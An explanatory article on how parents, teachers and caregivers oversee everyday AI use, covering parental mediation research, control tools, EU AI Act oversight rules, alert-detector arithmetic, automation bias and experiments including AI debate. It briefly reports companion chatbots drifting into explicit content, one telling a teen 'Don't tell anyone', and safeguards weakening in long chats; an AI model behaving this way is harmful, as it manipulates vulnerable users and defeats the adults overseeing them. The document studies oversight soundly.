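# Oversight of AI by parents, teachers and caregivers

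## Who supervises everyday AI use, and how

People use AI systems for homework, advice, company and much else, mostly without professional supervision. If anyone supervises, it is usually a parent, teacher, relative or care worker who happens to be nearby. Such a person is a bystander, meaning someone close to an AI user who oversees that use without training in AI oversight. Many bystanders only watch, but others make rules, take phones away or start awkward conversations. How much they can do depends on the setting.

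At home, a teenager may talk to a chatbot on a phone in a bedroom with the door shut. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a forum post by a parent whose child talked to Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, for three hours a night, "like a friend". The parent knew which app the child was using and for how long, but would have had to open the log to learn what the child was typing.

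In a classroom, thirty pupils might each be working through fractions with an AI tutor, a chatbot that explains steps and asks questions. Because the pupils type, the teacher hears almost nothing, and can read perhaps two screens at a time while walking between the desks. Each pupil gets a slightly different explanation. If an explanation is wrong, or a pupil has stopped working on fractions, the teacher may not find out unless a pupil raises a hand.

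A person with dementia may talk to a companion device while the relative who looks after them is at work or asleep. The University of New Hampshire (2026) has tested an AI-enabled robot in the homes of people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, partly to reduce the burden on caregivers, who are often family members. ElliQ, a tabletop robot, is sold to older people more generally. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a widower living alone who has had one for about four years. It greets him each morning, asks how he slept and tells him the weather. According to Berlinger et al. (2026), ElliQ can also notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. The maker's page defines a caregiver as the primary contact who can use the full caregiver app, a definition that does not require any training.

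### The adult nearby and the trained reviewer

AI companies also employ people to review worrying conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when the company's systems detect a ChatGPT user who is planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team trained in its usage policies. The team can ban the account, and OpenAI may call the police if someone is in imminent danger. When the systems flag a teenager's conversation for self-harm, specially trained reviewers check for signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

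Unlike these reviewers, who are trained and do the work as a job, parents supervise AI use without training and alongside cooking and childcare. They generally can't read a flagged conversation, as reviewers do, even if the child has linked an account to theirs so that they can change settings and receive alerts. OpenAI gives linked parents no access to a teenager's chats. Parents also have less power to intervene, because a teenager can unlink from them at any time, though they are notified, whereas a reviewer can close the account. Bystanders have even less power over another adult's use. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, for example, works only if the adult user chooses to name someone, and that person's role is to receive a notice when the system identifies a serious concern about suicide.

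The reviewers also see only what automated detection passes to them, and they know the person only through text, while a bystander knows what the person is normally like. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn’t know why* (2025) describes a girl who had just finished fifth grade and had been gregarious and close to her family. Over the summer, before her mother found the AI chat logs, she grew quiet and spent more and more time shut in her room. A reviewer reading those logs would not have known what she was like before. Her mother could also knock on her door, sit with her or take her to a doctor, which nobody at a technology company can do.

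But a parent can know a child well and have no idea what AI the child is talking to. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who took her own life, told CBS News that they had carefully monitored her life online and off. They had never heard of Character.AI, which the police found open on her phone. "I didn't know I needed to look for it," her mother said. Journalists mostly hear about cases that ended badly, so stories like this one don't show how often an attentive adult notices in time.

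### Parental mediation

Researchers call the whole of what parents do to manage a child's use of media parental mediation, whether or not software plays any part in it. The idea grew up around television. Livingstone and Helsper (2008), in *Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use*, took three forms from the television research and restated them for any medium:

- Active mediation is talking about the content while the child is using the medium. The talk may be explanation, praise or criticism.
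- Restrictive mediation is setting rules on time, place or content, with or without discussing the reasons.
- Co-use means that the parent stays and shares the experience without commenting on it.

A father who watches a cartoon with his son is co-using. When he tells his son that real people don't get up after a fall like that, he is now practicing active mediation.

Livingstone and Helsper then asked whether these forms held for the internet. In a British survey from early 2004, they asked parents about 24 rules and practices. They used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, to sort the replies for 12–17-year-olds into four groups. The first, active co-use, included sitting nearby, watching the screen, helping and talking. The second, interaction restrictions, covered bans on contact with other people, such as e-mail and chat. The third, technical restrictions, consisted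 mostly of filters. The fourth, monitoring, involved checking afterwards which sites the child had visited or reading the child's e-mail.

Television researchers had treated talking with a child and sitting with a child as separate categories, but Livingstone and Helsper found that the two had merged. Their explanation is sensible: a family can watch television in near silence, but a parent who sits down at a computer with a child will probably say something about what the child is doing. Only the interaction restrictions were associated with teenagers reporting fewer risks, so the categories describe what parents do without establishing that it helps.

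In *Exploring Families’ Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) extended this work to ChatGPT. They interviewed 12 families and sorted what the parents did into four categories: instructive, restrictive, co-use and supervision. The categories come from a 2014 scheme by Nikken and Jansz, so they derive only indirectly from Livingstone and Helsper. Instructive mediation is another name for active mediation, such as explaining that a chatbot makes mistakes. Restrictive mediation still means limiting or refusing access. Co-use and supervision are easy to confuse, and Berkane and colleagues later distinguished them more clearly. They defined co-use as taking part in the exchange with the AI, and supervision as keeping watch without taking part. Supervision therefore includes putting the computer in the living room and reading the chat log after the child's bedtime.

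A chatbot gives parents and children more to discuss than a television programme, where parents mostly explain what is on the screen. A child using a chatbot also has to learn how to ask questions and how far to believe the answers. *Designing Human-mediated AI Guidance* (2026) cites research in which parents reinterpreted AI answers for their children, guided their prompt writing and gradually gave them more independence.

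Each form of oversight has drawbacks, which Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026) summarise from earlier studies in *Exploring AI Companions Together*. Active co-use can reduce conflict but takes up a lot of time. Restriction quickly reduces exposure to harmful content, but children who have only ever been restricted may not learn to handle that content. Monitoring lets parents supervise without being present, but children who find it invasive may become secretive. These tensions tend to get worse in adolescence, when children want more privacy.

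Nearly all of this research is about parents. The same four forms of supervision apply well enough to teachers, but less well to caregivers of adults, because a rule that is ordinary for a ten-year-old can be a serious imposition on an eighty-year-old.

### What the tools let an adult do

The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, groups safety controls by whether they run on the device, inside an app, or in a third-party product. This grouping helps someone find a setting, but sorting the controls by what they let the adult do is more useful for thinking about supervision.

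The bluntest tools either allow or block a person's access to an AI. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google Family Link, which lets a guardian switch a child's access to the Gemini chatbot on or off.

Other tools limit AI use without blocking it entirely. In ChatGPT, for example, a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can set quiet hours, a daily period when the teenager's account does not work.

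Logs and summaries let the adult see what the person and the AI have written to each other. A teacher dashboard, for example, is a screen that shows a teacher what the pupils in a class are asking an AI tool and what it answers, either in full or summarized.

Alert systems monitor AI use and notify the adult only when something triggers them. ChatGPT, for example, notifies a linked parent when the company's systems and reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm, among other triggers.

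Finally, an adult can intervene during the conversation. One parent whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed screens the child's prompts before they go to ChatGPT. Driscoll and colleagues describe the available controls as mainly coarse-grained, setting whether, when and where a child can use AI, and ChatGPT's parental controls provide no real-time monitoring. For now, an adult who wants to intervene mid-conversation mostly has to sit next to the person using the AI.

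Each kind of tool requires something different from the adult. To block an app, a parent must know that it exists, which Juliana Peralta's parents did not. To use logs, someone must have time to read them. Alerts take very little time, but the adult has to trust the software to pick out the right moments and know how to respond.

### How a conversation differs from a website or a film

Adults can usually judge older media directly. A film has a rating and a running time, and a doubtful parent can watch it first. A website has an address, which a filter can block. Driscoll and colleagues describe chatbot output as open-ended, with no fixed resource behind it. The system writes each answer for one user and may answer the same question differently tomorrow, so a parent can't preview it. A filter also can't block just the risky uses by address, because homework help, story-writing and emotional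 support all come through the same text box. A parent who blocks the chatbot to prevent one of these uses also blocks the others.

Privacy made supervision difficult well before chatbots. In 2008 Livingstone and Helsper explained that the internet was harder to share than television because the screen was small, only one person could hold the mouse, the computer often stood in a private room, and a casual glance missed whatever was in the other windows. A chatbot conversation is even harder to supervise because it includes no second person who might notice something and speak up. Gupta and colleagues add that talk with AI companions, chatbots built for friendship or romance, depends so much on context that outsiders have trouble understanding it even when they can read the text.

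Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) shows how completely private conversations with AI can be, for adults as well as children. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had been confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her parents, closest friend and human therapist had not known how bad things were. They learned of the conversation only months later, when the friend asked to see Sophie's laptop.

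One chat transcript ran to nearly 1,800 pages, which would take about sixty hours to read at two minutes a page. Few parents or caregivers could keep up with that much reading. They could instead count the hours someone spends on the app, but as Gupta and colleagues point out, this gives little idea of what that person talked about.

Length also matters because a conversation can become risky gradually. One parent in the posts that Berkane and colleagues collected read back through a chat history and found that it had begun harmlessly and drifted into explicit content. In such a conversation, there may be no single message that would prompt a watching adult to step in. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the same point about danger to life: a request that looks ordinary can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, and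 those signs may be in a separate conversation. The company now has a model write short notes on earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. A parent who opens a single chat has no such notes, but may remember relevant events outside it, such as a terrible day at school earlier that week.

A chatbot's behaviour can also change over the course of a conversation. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken over long ones. It has worked on the problem since. But even a careful parent who tries a chatbot for ten minutes before allowing it may miss problems that emerge when the child talks to it for longer.

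Adults outside the chat therefore see a skewed sample of what happens in it. Berkane and colleagues compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums, all about young people's use of AI companions. Parents raised sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content in 47% of their posts and teenagers in 6%. Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts and parents in 5%. The parents' figures are rough, since there were few posts and people tend to write to a parenting forum when something has already gone wrong. Still, the proposed explanation is persuasive. Parents notice use that leaves a trace outside the chat, as three hours a night does, or that stands out in the log, as explicit messages do. A teenager venting about a fight with a friend does neither, so a parent will usually hear about that conversation only if the teenager mentions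 it.

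## What effective supervision requires, in theory

A parent who could see the whole of a child's chat would not necessarily supervise it well. She might read every line and misjudge it, or judge it correctly and have no idea what to do next. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what else a supervisor needs. They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argued that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if that person has four things:

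- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it through, which takes a clear head and sustained attention.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of the user and others.

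A person can reliably avert a danger only if some action would avert it, and the person knows which action that is, can carry it out and wants to. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, parents who had no means of learning about a danger are not to blame for failing to prevent it.

This is conceptual analysis, not an experimental finding. Most of the examples involve people at work, such as someone supervising a factory robot or checking an AI tool that assesses university applications. But the conditions also fit families, because power over the system's effects is enough, even without control of the system itself. For example, a father who can't change what ChatGPT tells his daughter may still be able to change what she does in response.

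### The conditions at home, in class and in care

Knowing enough means both seeing what is happening and being able to judge it. A teacher with a dashboard can in principle see every pupil's chat, and will spot a wrong explanation of fractions because she knows the subject. Similarly, Sterz and colleagues say that doctors may be better at catching a system's wrong diagnoses if they know the disease well. But when a pupil types "what's the point", knowing about fractions won't help the teacher judge whether the pupil is bored or in despair. A parent might recognise the mood but may see none of the chat.

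A woman whose father has dementia may be at work while he talks to a companion device, and he may not remember the conversation well enough to describe it. If she could see that the device had told him his brother was coming on Sunday, she would know whether that was true, but a care worker who started last week probably would not.

A supervisor's power is easy to overestimate, because a control can exist without making any difference. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" and give the example of a broken stop button. Blocking one chatbot comes close to being a pseudo-option if a teenager can open another in a minute.

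An official power can also be useless if the supervisor lacks the time or support to use it. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. A teaching assistant could be in a similar position if allowed to switch off an AI tutor that the head teacher has just bought.

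Families also have power outside the software, but they can misuse it. A son who takes away his mother's companion robot because he finds it creepy may remove some risk, but he isn't giving proper weight to her interests, so his intentions don't fit the role of supervisor.

Having no power may also make people feel that they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and felt that they had less to do with the drone's crash. The experiment was not about families, but parents might react similarly if they are alerted to a problem and can do nothing about it.

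Attention is scarce in all three settings. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and conclude that the oversight would fail. Reading a child's chats can be similarly dull, with page after page about homework and football. A relative exhausted from getting up three times a night to help someone with dementia will also have little attention left for chat logs.

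A supervisor's motives can conflict, even when the supervisor is a parent who cares about the user more than most paid reviewers could. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must pick the best job candidates and also check the AI hiring tool for unfairness. At home, a chatbot may keep a child busy while a parent cooks, and a companion robot may give a tired daughter an evening off from caregiving. Because the AI helps them, neither adult has much reason to look for problems with it.

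*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making oversight stimulating and giving people autonomy in how they do it, which could help them stay attentive and motivated. A school could give a teacher a free period to check chats, but no one schedules a parent's evening around oversight, so a tool for parents has to work in the few minutes they have.

### Requiring oversight by law

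Some laws require a human to oversee an AI system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found two flaws in this approach. The first is that most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require. They reject accurate advice from algorithms and accept bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer can also increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

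The second flaw follows from the first, because requiring oversight that doesn't work gives a false sense of security and shifts the blame for failures onto front-line staff, who have little control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because the person nearest the failure takes the damage and shields the technology.

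The first flaw applies only partly to parents. Green's evidence is largely about people checking predictions, such as judges looking at a defendant's risk score, and governments often adopt these algorithms because they predict better than officials do. A parent instead judges whether a conversation is good for a particular child, and usually has information about the child that the system lacks. The second flaw applies more fully, since a company can point to its parental controls after a child comes to harm, whether or not the controls work.

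Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that the evidence is mixed, but cite cases where people did catch a system's errors, and they warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has made clear what it requires. Green doesn't want to abolish oversight either, but proposes that government agencies should have to show evidence that a form of it works before they rely on it. That would be a sensible standard for parental controls too.

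The European Union's AI Act goes further than simply requiring a human to be present. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
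- disregard or override that output;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the 2026 amendments kept this wording.

These requirements cover knowledge and power well but, as Sterz and colleagues note, contain little about motive. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI, and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A teacher who trusts a dashboard because they don't have time to read thirty chats needs more time, which a warning about over-reliance won't provide.

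The requirements don't apply to parents. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes doesn't count as a deployer. Parents therefore have no duty to be competent, and Article 26 doesn't require any organisation to train them. The same is true of relatives who look after someone at home.

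Schools and care providers can be deployers, but these rules apply to them only if the system is high-risk. That depends on its intended purpose, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In education, the high-risk purposes include deciding who gets a place, evaluating learning outcomes and monitoring pupils during tests. An AI tutor that grades pupils' work is therefore more likely to be high-risk than one that only explains fractions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the draft guidelines, so a company can't avoid the rules because a teacher makes the final decision.

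None of these high-risk rules apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the listed uses include education.

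The same amendment weakened a broader duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations previously had to do what they could to ensure that staff knew enough about it. Now they have to help staff learn about AI, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Alerts demand little of an adult's attention, but because crises are rare, many of the alerts from even a good detector are false alarms.

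Suppose that 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts, and that 100 of them have a crisis conversation in a given week. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the 100. If it has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 teenagers who are not in crisis. Parents receive 1,089 alerts, of which only 90, or about 8%, point to a real danger. This share is called the positive predictive value.

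A stricter detector waits for clearer signs before it raises an alert:

| | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Crises flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Crises missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alerts | 999 | about 100 |
| Positive predictive value | about 8% | about 38% |

The lenient detector finds 30 more teenagers in crisis than the strict one and sends about 900 more false alerts, or 30 for each extra teenager found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how parents respond to a false alert. Thirty awkward talks over dinner may be worth it to reach one suicidal child. The harm is greater if parents search bedrooms or confiscate phones, and teenagers may then learn to hide their distress.

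The result also depends on how common crises are. If 1,000 of the 100,000 teenagers were in crisis, the lenient detector's positive predictive value would rise to about 48%. Alerts would therefore be more reliable for a group known to be at high risk than for teenagers in general.

A second check can ease the trade-off. Suppose trained reviewers read everything the lenient detector flags, pass on 90% of the real crises and dismiss 90% of the false alarms. Parents would then receive 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 45%. This does better than the strict detector on both sensitivity and positive predictive value. However, strangers would read more than a thousand teenagers' private conversations each week, and parents would have to wait for the review before being alerted.

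### The chain from a crisis to help

Even a correct alert helps only if several other things go right. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 10% of teenagers have linked accounts, the detector catches 60% of crises, parents read 70% of alerts in time, and 50% of their responses help. Of every 100 teenagers in crisis, 10 have linked accounts, 6 of these trigger an alert, about 4 have a parent who reads it in time, and about 2 get help:

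0.10 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.021

The table gives the result of improving one link while the others stay the same.

| Link | Starting value | Crises helped per 100 if it rises by 10 points | Crises helped per 100 if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts linked | 10% | 4.2 | 21 |
| Crises detected | 60% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Alerts read in time | 70% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Responses that help | 50% | 2.5 | 4.2 |

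On these numbers, improving linking could help far more teenagers than improving any other step. Doubling the rate at any step would double the result, but only the linking rate is low enough to double more than once. Even with perfect detection, reading and response, the system would help only 10 teenagers in 100, because the other 90 have no linked parent to alert. If linking reached 50%, the rate of helpful responses would limit the result just as much.

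The calculation assumes that the links don't affect one another, but they probably do. Families that link accounts may be the ones that already talk openly, while a teenager in serious trouble may refuse to link. Doubling the number of linked accounts might therefore help fewer than twice as many teenagers in crisis.

More sensitive detection could also make parents less responsive, because it produces more false alerts. Replacing the strict detector with the lenient one would raise the number of teenagers helped from about 2.1 to 3.2 per 100 if parents still read 70% of alerts in time. If the extra false alerts lowered that share below about 47%, the lenient detector would help fewer teenagers than the strict one.

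The calculation probably undervalues better responses, because a parent who knows how to talk to a suicidal child can use that knowledge whether they learn of the danger from an alert or from the child. The calculation also leaves out harmful responses, such as punishing a child for what the alert revealed.

### Alert fatigue, over-reliance and diffusion of responsibility

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after receiving too many alerts, especially false ones. It is a familiar problem in hospitals, where monitors sound all day, but most parents would get far fewer alerts than a nurse. The average parent of one linked teenager would receive an alert about once every two years with the lenient detector and about once every twelve years with the strict one.

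A school counsellor responsible for 1,000 pupils would get about 11 alerts a week from the lenient detector, and about 10 of them would be false. Alert fatigue is therefore a much more serious concern for school staff than for parents, and researchers now study the workload that false alarms create for staff. Some parents could still be affected, because false alerts won't be spread evenly. A teenager who writes horror stories with a chatbot might set off one after another. A parent who gets only two alerts in four years may also doubt the second if the first was false.

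Over-reliance on automation, or automation bias, probably carries over to parents more strongly. One of the two kinds of error Green describes is the commission error, in which someone follows a system's advice even though it is wrong. The European Union document cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. A parent who confronts a child because of a false alert makes the same kind of error.

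In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. This may be the greater danger for parents, because they will almost never get an alert. With the strict detector, a teenager whose parent gets no alert in a given week has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in crisis, compared with 1 in 1,000 for all linked teenagers. The lack of an alert is mildly reassuring, but the detector misses 40 of the 100 teenagers in crisis. A parent who stops asking how things are, assuming the app would have alerted them to a problem, could fail to notice that their child is one of those 40.

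Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system because nothing has gone wrong for a while. According to Green, training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and a more promising approach is to ask people to make a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's suggestion. A teacher could read part of a pupil's chat before opening the AI-written summary, but a parent without access to the chat couldn't do this.

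Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when other people could act instead. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students sat in separate rooms, talking over an intercom, and heard another student apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

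When only one parent receives an alert, this effect should be weak, because that parent is like the students who thought they were the only listener. It could return if two parents get the same message and each assumes the other has dealt with it. A parent might also assume that the company's reviewers or the school have taken charge, though the experiment is a looser comparison here, because reviewers have a job to do and the other students did not.

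The effect is more likely in schools and care homes, where an alert may go to a shared inbox or arrive as one shift hands over to the next. Adult siblings who share the care of a parent could have the same problem. An organisation or family can reduce the risk by making one named person responsible for each alert, with a second person to take over if the first does not confirm that they have read it.

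## Experiments on how well untrained adults judge AI output

An adult who reads a child's conversation with an AI may have to judge both whether the AI's answers are correct and whether the child is in trouble. A teenager can be in despair even when everything the chatbot writes is true. Most experiments with untrained adults are about correctness, probably because researchers can check an answer against known facts much more easily than they can establish whether a particular teenager was in danger.

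### Parents and experts reading the same chats

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how adults judge whether a young person is in trouble. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 logs of their Character.AI conversations, and the researchers picked eight excerpts. In one, a teenager talks about fear and pain with Michael Myers, the killer from the *Halloween* films. In another, a character comforts a lonely teenager who has been bullied.

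Eight American parents and 13 experts with a degree or work experience in developmental psychology each read up to four excerpts. They commented aloud as they read, rated how serious each risk was, and suggested what should happen next. The full interviews took two to three hours, and four experts completed only part of the study.

Parents tended to react to single events, and could rate a whole exchange as high risk because of one mention of suicide or one flirtatious line. Experts looked for patterns, such as whether a teenager kept bringing up self-harm or spent so many hours with the AI that it was replacing friends.

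The two groups also noticed different things. Parents often objected to values they didn't want their children to learn. One complained, for example, that a scene looked like a one-night stand. Experts paid more attention to what the teenager was learning about consent or conflict. They also noticed hints that the AI had ignored. One said that when a young person mentions being hurt by others, she would want to know what they meant. But parents could spot manipulation too. One mother singled out the AI's line "Don't tell anyone" because it reminded her of grooming.

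Many parents wanted to be told about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as crises. One parent wanted a notification "even if it's the most minor conversation". Experts generally wanted to alert parents only to crises, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, and otherwise preferred to point the teenager to a hotline or a professional. They worried that teenagers would stop confiding in an AI that reported to their parents, and that some parents would overreact.

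The groups were closer on suicide than this contrast suggests. One expert thought any mention of it should be reported, as it would be in a counselling session. Another would suggest a hotline after a passing mention and notify the parents if the mentions became a pattern.

Parents therefore seemed to have a lower threshold than experts for judging that a chat showed a crisis. A lower threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms. The study doesn't show which group was right, because the researchers didn't independently assess how much danger each teenager was in. They also told everyone that the AI's developers had flagged these chats for discussion. At home, parents would have no such warning and would have to spot the worrying passage among pages of harmless chat.

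The experts' approach would also take a parent much longer. Some full conversations took up to 40 minutes to read, so the researchers used excerpts. A pattern may also become visible only over several conversations. The study is good evidence about how adults interpret signs of trouble that someone has pointed out, but it didn't test whether they would notice those signs themselves.

### Telling pupils' writing from AI writing

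Several experiments have tested whether teachers can recognise AI writing. This skill differs from judging whether an answer is correct or whether a child is in trouble, but it matters for oversight because teachers can't supervise AI use they don't know about. The experiments also show how far teachers' confidence can be trusted.

*Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, one with 89 trainee teachers in Germany and one with 200 experienced teachers, mostly in Britain and North America. Each teacher saw four English essays, two by German or Swiss pupils learning English and two by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to write one weak essay and one strong one. Teachers said whether a pupil or ChatGPT had written each essay and how sure they were, on a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

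| | Trainee teachers | Experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays identified correctly | 45.1% | 37.8% |
| Weak AI essays only | 40.2% | 11.0% |
| Strong AI essays only | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| Pupils' essays identified correctly | 53.7% | 73.0% |
| Average confidence, AI essays | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| Average confidence, pupils' essays | 76.9% | 79.6% |

The trainee teachers did no better than chance at telling ChatGPT's essays from pupils' essays, yet they were about 77% sure of their answers. Experienced teachers did better with strong essays but assumed that nearly all the weak ones were by pupils. Many apparently didn't consider that a pupil could ask ChatGPT for a weak essay. Neither group was reliably more confident when they were right, so their confidence was a poor guide to which judgements to trust.

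Those essays came from an early version of ChatGPT, and newer experiments have produced mostly similar results. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of people trying to recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance, while in six they concluded that people could. Sixty trainee teachers who judged school essays were right 49.9% of the time. Sixty-three German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. There were exceptions, including two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme and identified at least 97% of the AI-written statements. That sample is too small to generalise from.

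University teachers did somewhat better in *DEDICAITE*, an experiment in which 295 of them each judged one academic text and about 65% were right. Written instructions on which linguistic features to look for made no significant difference overall, but outside the humanities, 75% of teachers with instructions were right, compared with 59% of those without. Ability also varies from person to person. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), most of the admissions officers tested could partly separate AI essays from human ones, but one gave nearly every essay the same score.

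Practice with feedback seems to help people recognise AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to pick out the AI-written text in a series of pairs. Those told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence began to match their accuracy more closely. Teachers rarely get such feedback, because a teacher who mistakes an AI essay for a pupil's will probably never find out.

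These experiments may underestimate how well teachers can recognise AI writing, since a teacher who has read a pupil's work all year can notice a sudden change in style. But participants know that some of the texts are by an AI, which may give them an advantage over teachers. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, people who had been told they might be chatting with an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had not been told.

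### Correcting a wrong mark

Marking tests more directly whether teachers can spot an AI's mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's work with a deliberately wrong mark, which the researchers attributed either to an AI or to another teacher. In the example that Silicon Canals describes, the work deserved eight points but had received five, and the screen showed everything a teacher needed to see the error.

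The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark still was from the correct one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if teachers believed an AI had given the original mark than if they believed a colleague had. When the original mark was too generous, the gap did not differ significantly.

This is automation bias in people who knew how to do the task themselves. The 22% is a relative difference, so it doesn't mean that teachers generally let the AI's errors stand. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, teachers who described themselves as confident with technology were less likely than others to correct a harsh AI mark, as were younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees. A school that puts the teachers most confident with technology in charge of checking an AI tool might therefore be choosing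 the wrong people.

### Parents and health advice

Parents often have to judge information about subjects they don't know well. In a 2024 experiment by Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues, parents read health texts by ChatGPT and by healthcare professionals without knowing which was which. The sample was 116 parents, according to Vice's *Parents trust ChatGPT more than doctors, new study finds*. They rated how moral, trustworthy, expert and accurate each text seemed, and how likely they would be to rely on it. Many ratings didn't differ between the two sources, but where they did, parents found ChatGPT's text more trustworthy and accurate and were more willing to rely on it.

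The experiment measured how convincing the texts were. The parents didn't know who had written them, so headlines about parents trusting ChatGPT more than doctors overstated the result. An expert had supervised ChatGPT's writing, so the parents who trusted it may have been right to. To test whether parents can catch bad advice, researchers would have to include some, as Goulas and colleagues did with marks.

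The results do suggest that parents can't rely on style to recognize AI-written advice. Even professionals may not be able to. In another study that Ramos reviewed, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI answers from experts' answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether untrained adults could tell true health claims from false ones. They recruited 68 people through an online research platform, half of whom accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. Before getting any help, participants judged about 62% of the claims correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

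### Help from a second AI

People who know less than the AI they are judging might do better with help from another AI. In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong about half the time.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and mainstream and sceptical participants improved by similar amounts. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When participants started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, about half changed their minds. Participants were overconfident with either kind of help, though less so after a debate.

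Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with obscure scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to hold a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, participants did only slightly better than guessing. Combining the separate votes of several people raised group accuracy from 43% to 63%, but few families have several adults free to read a debate.

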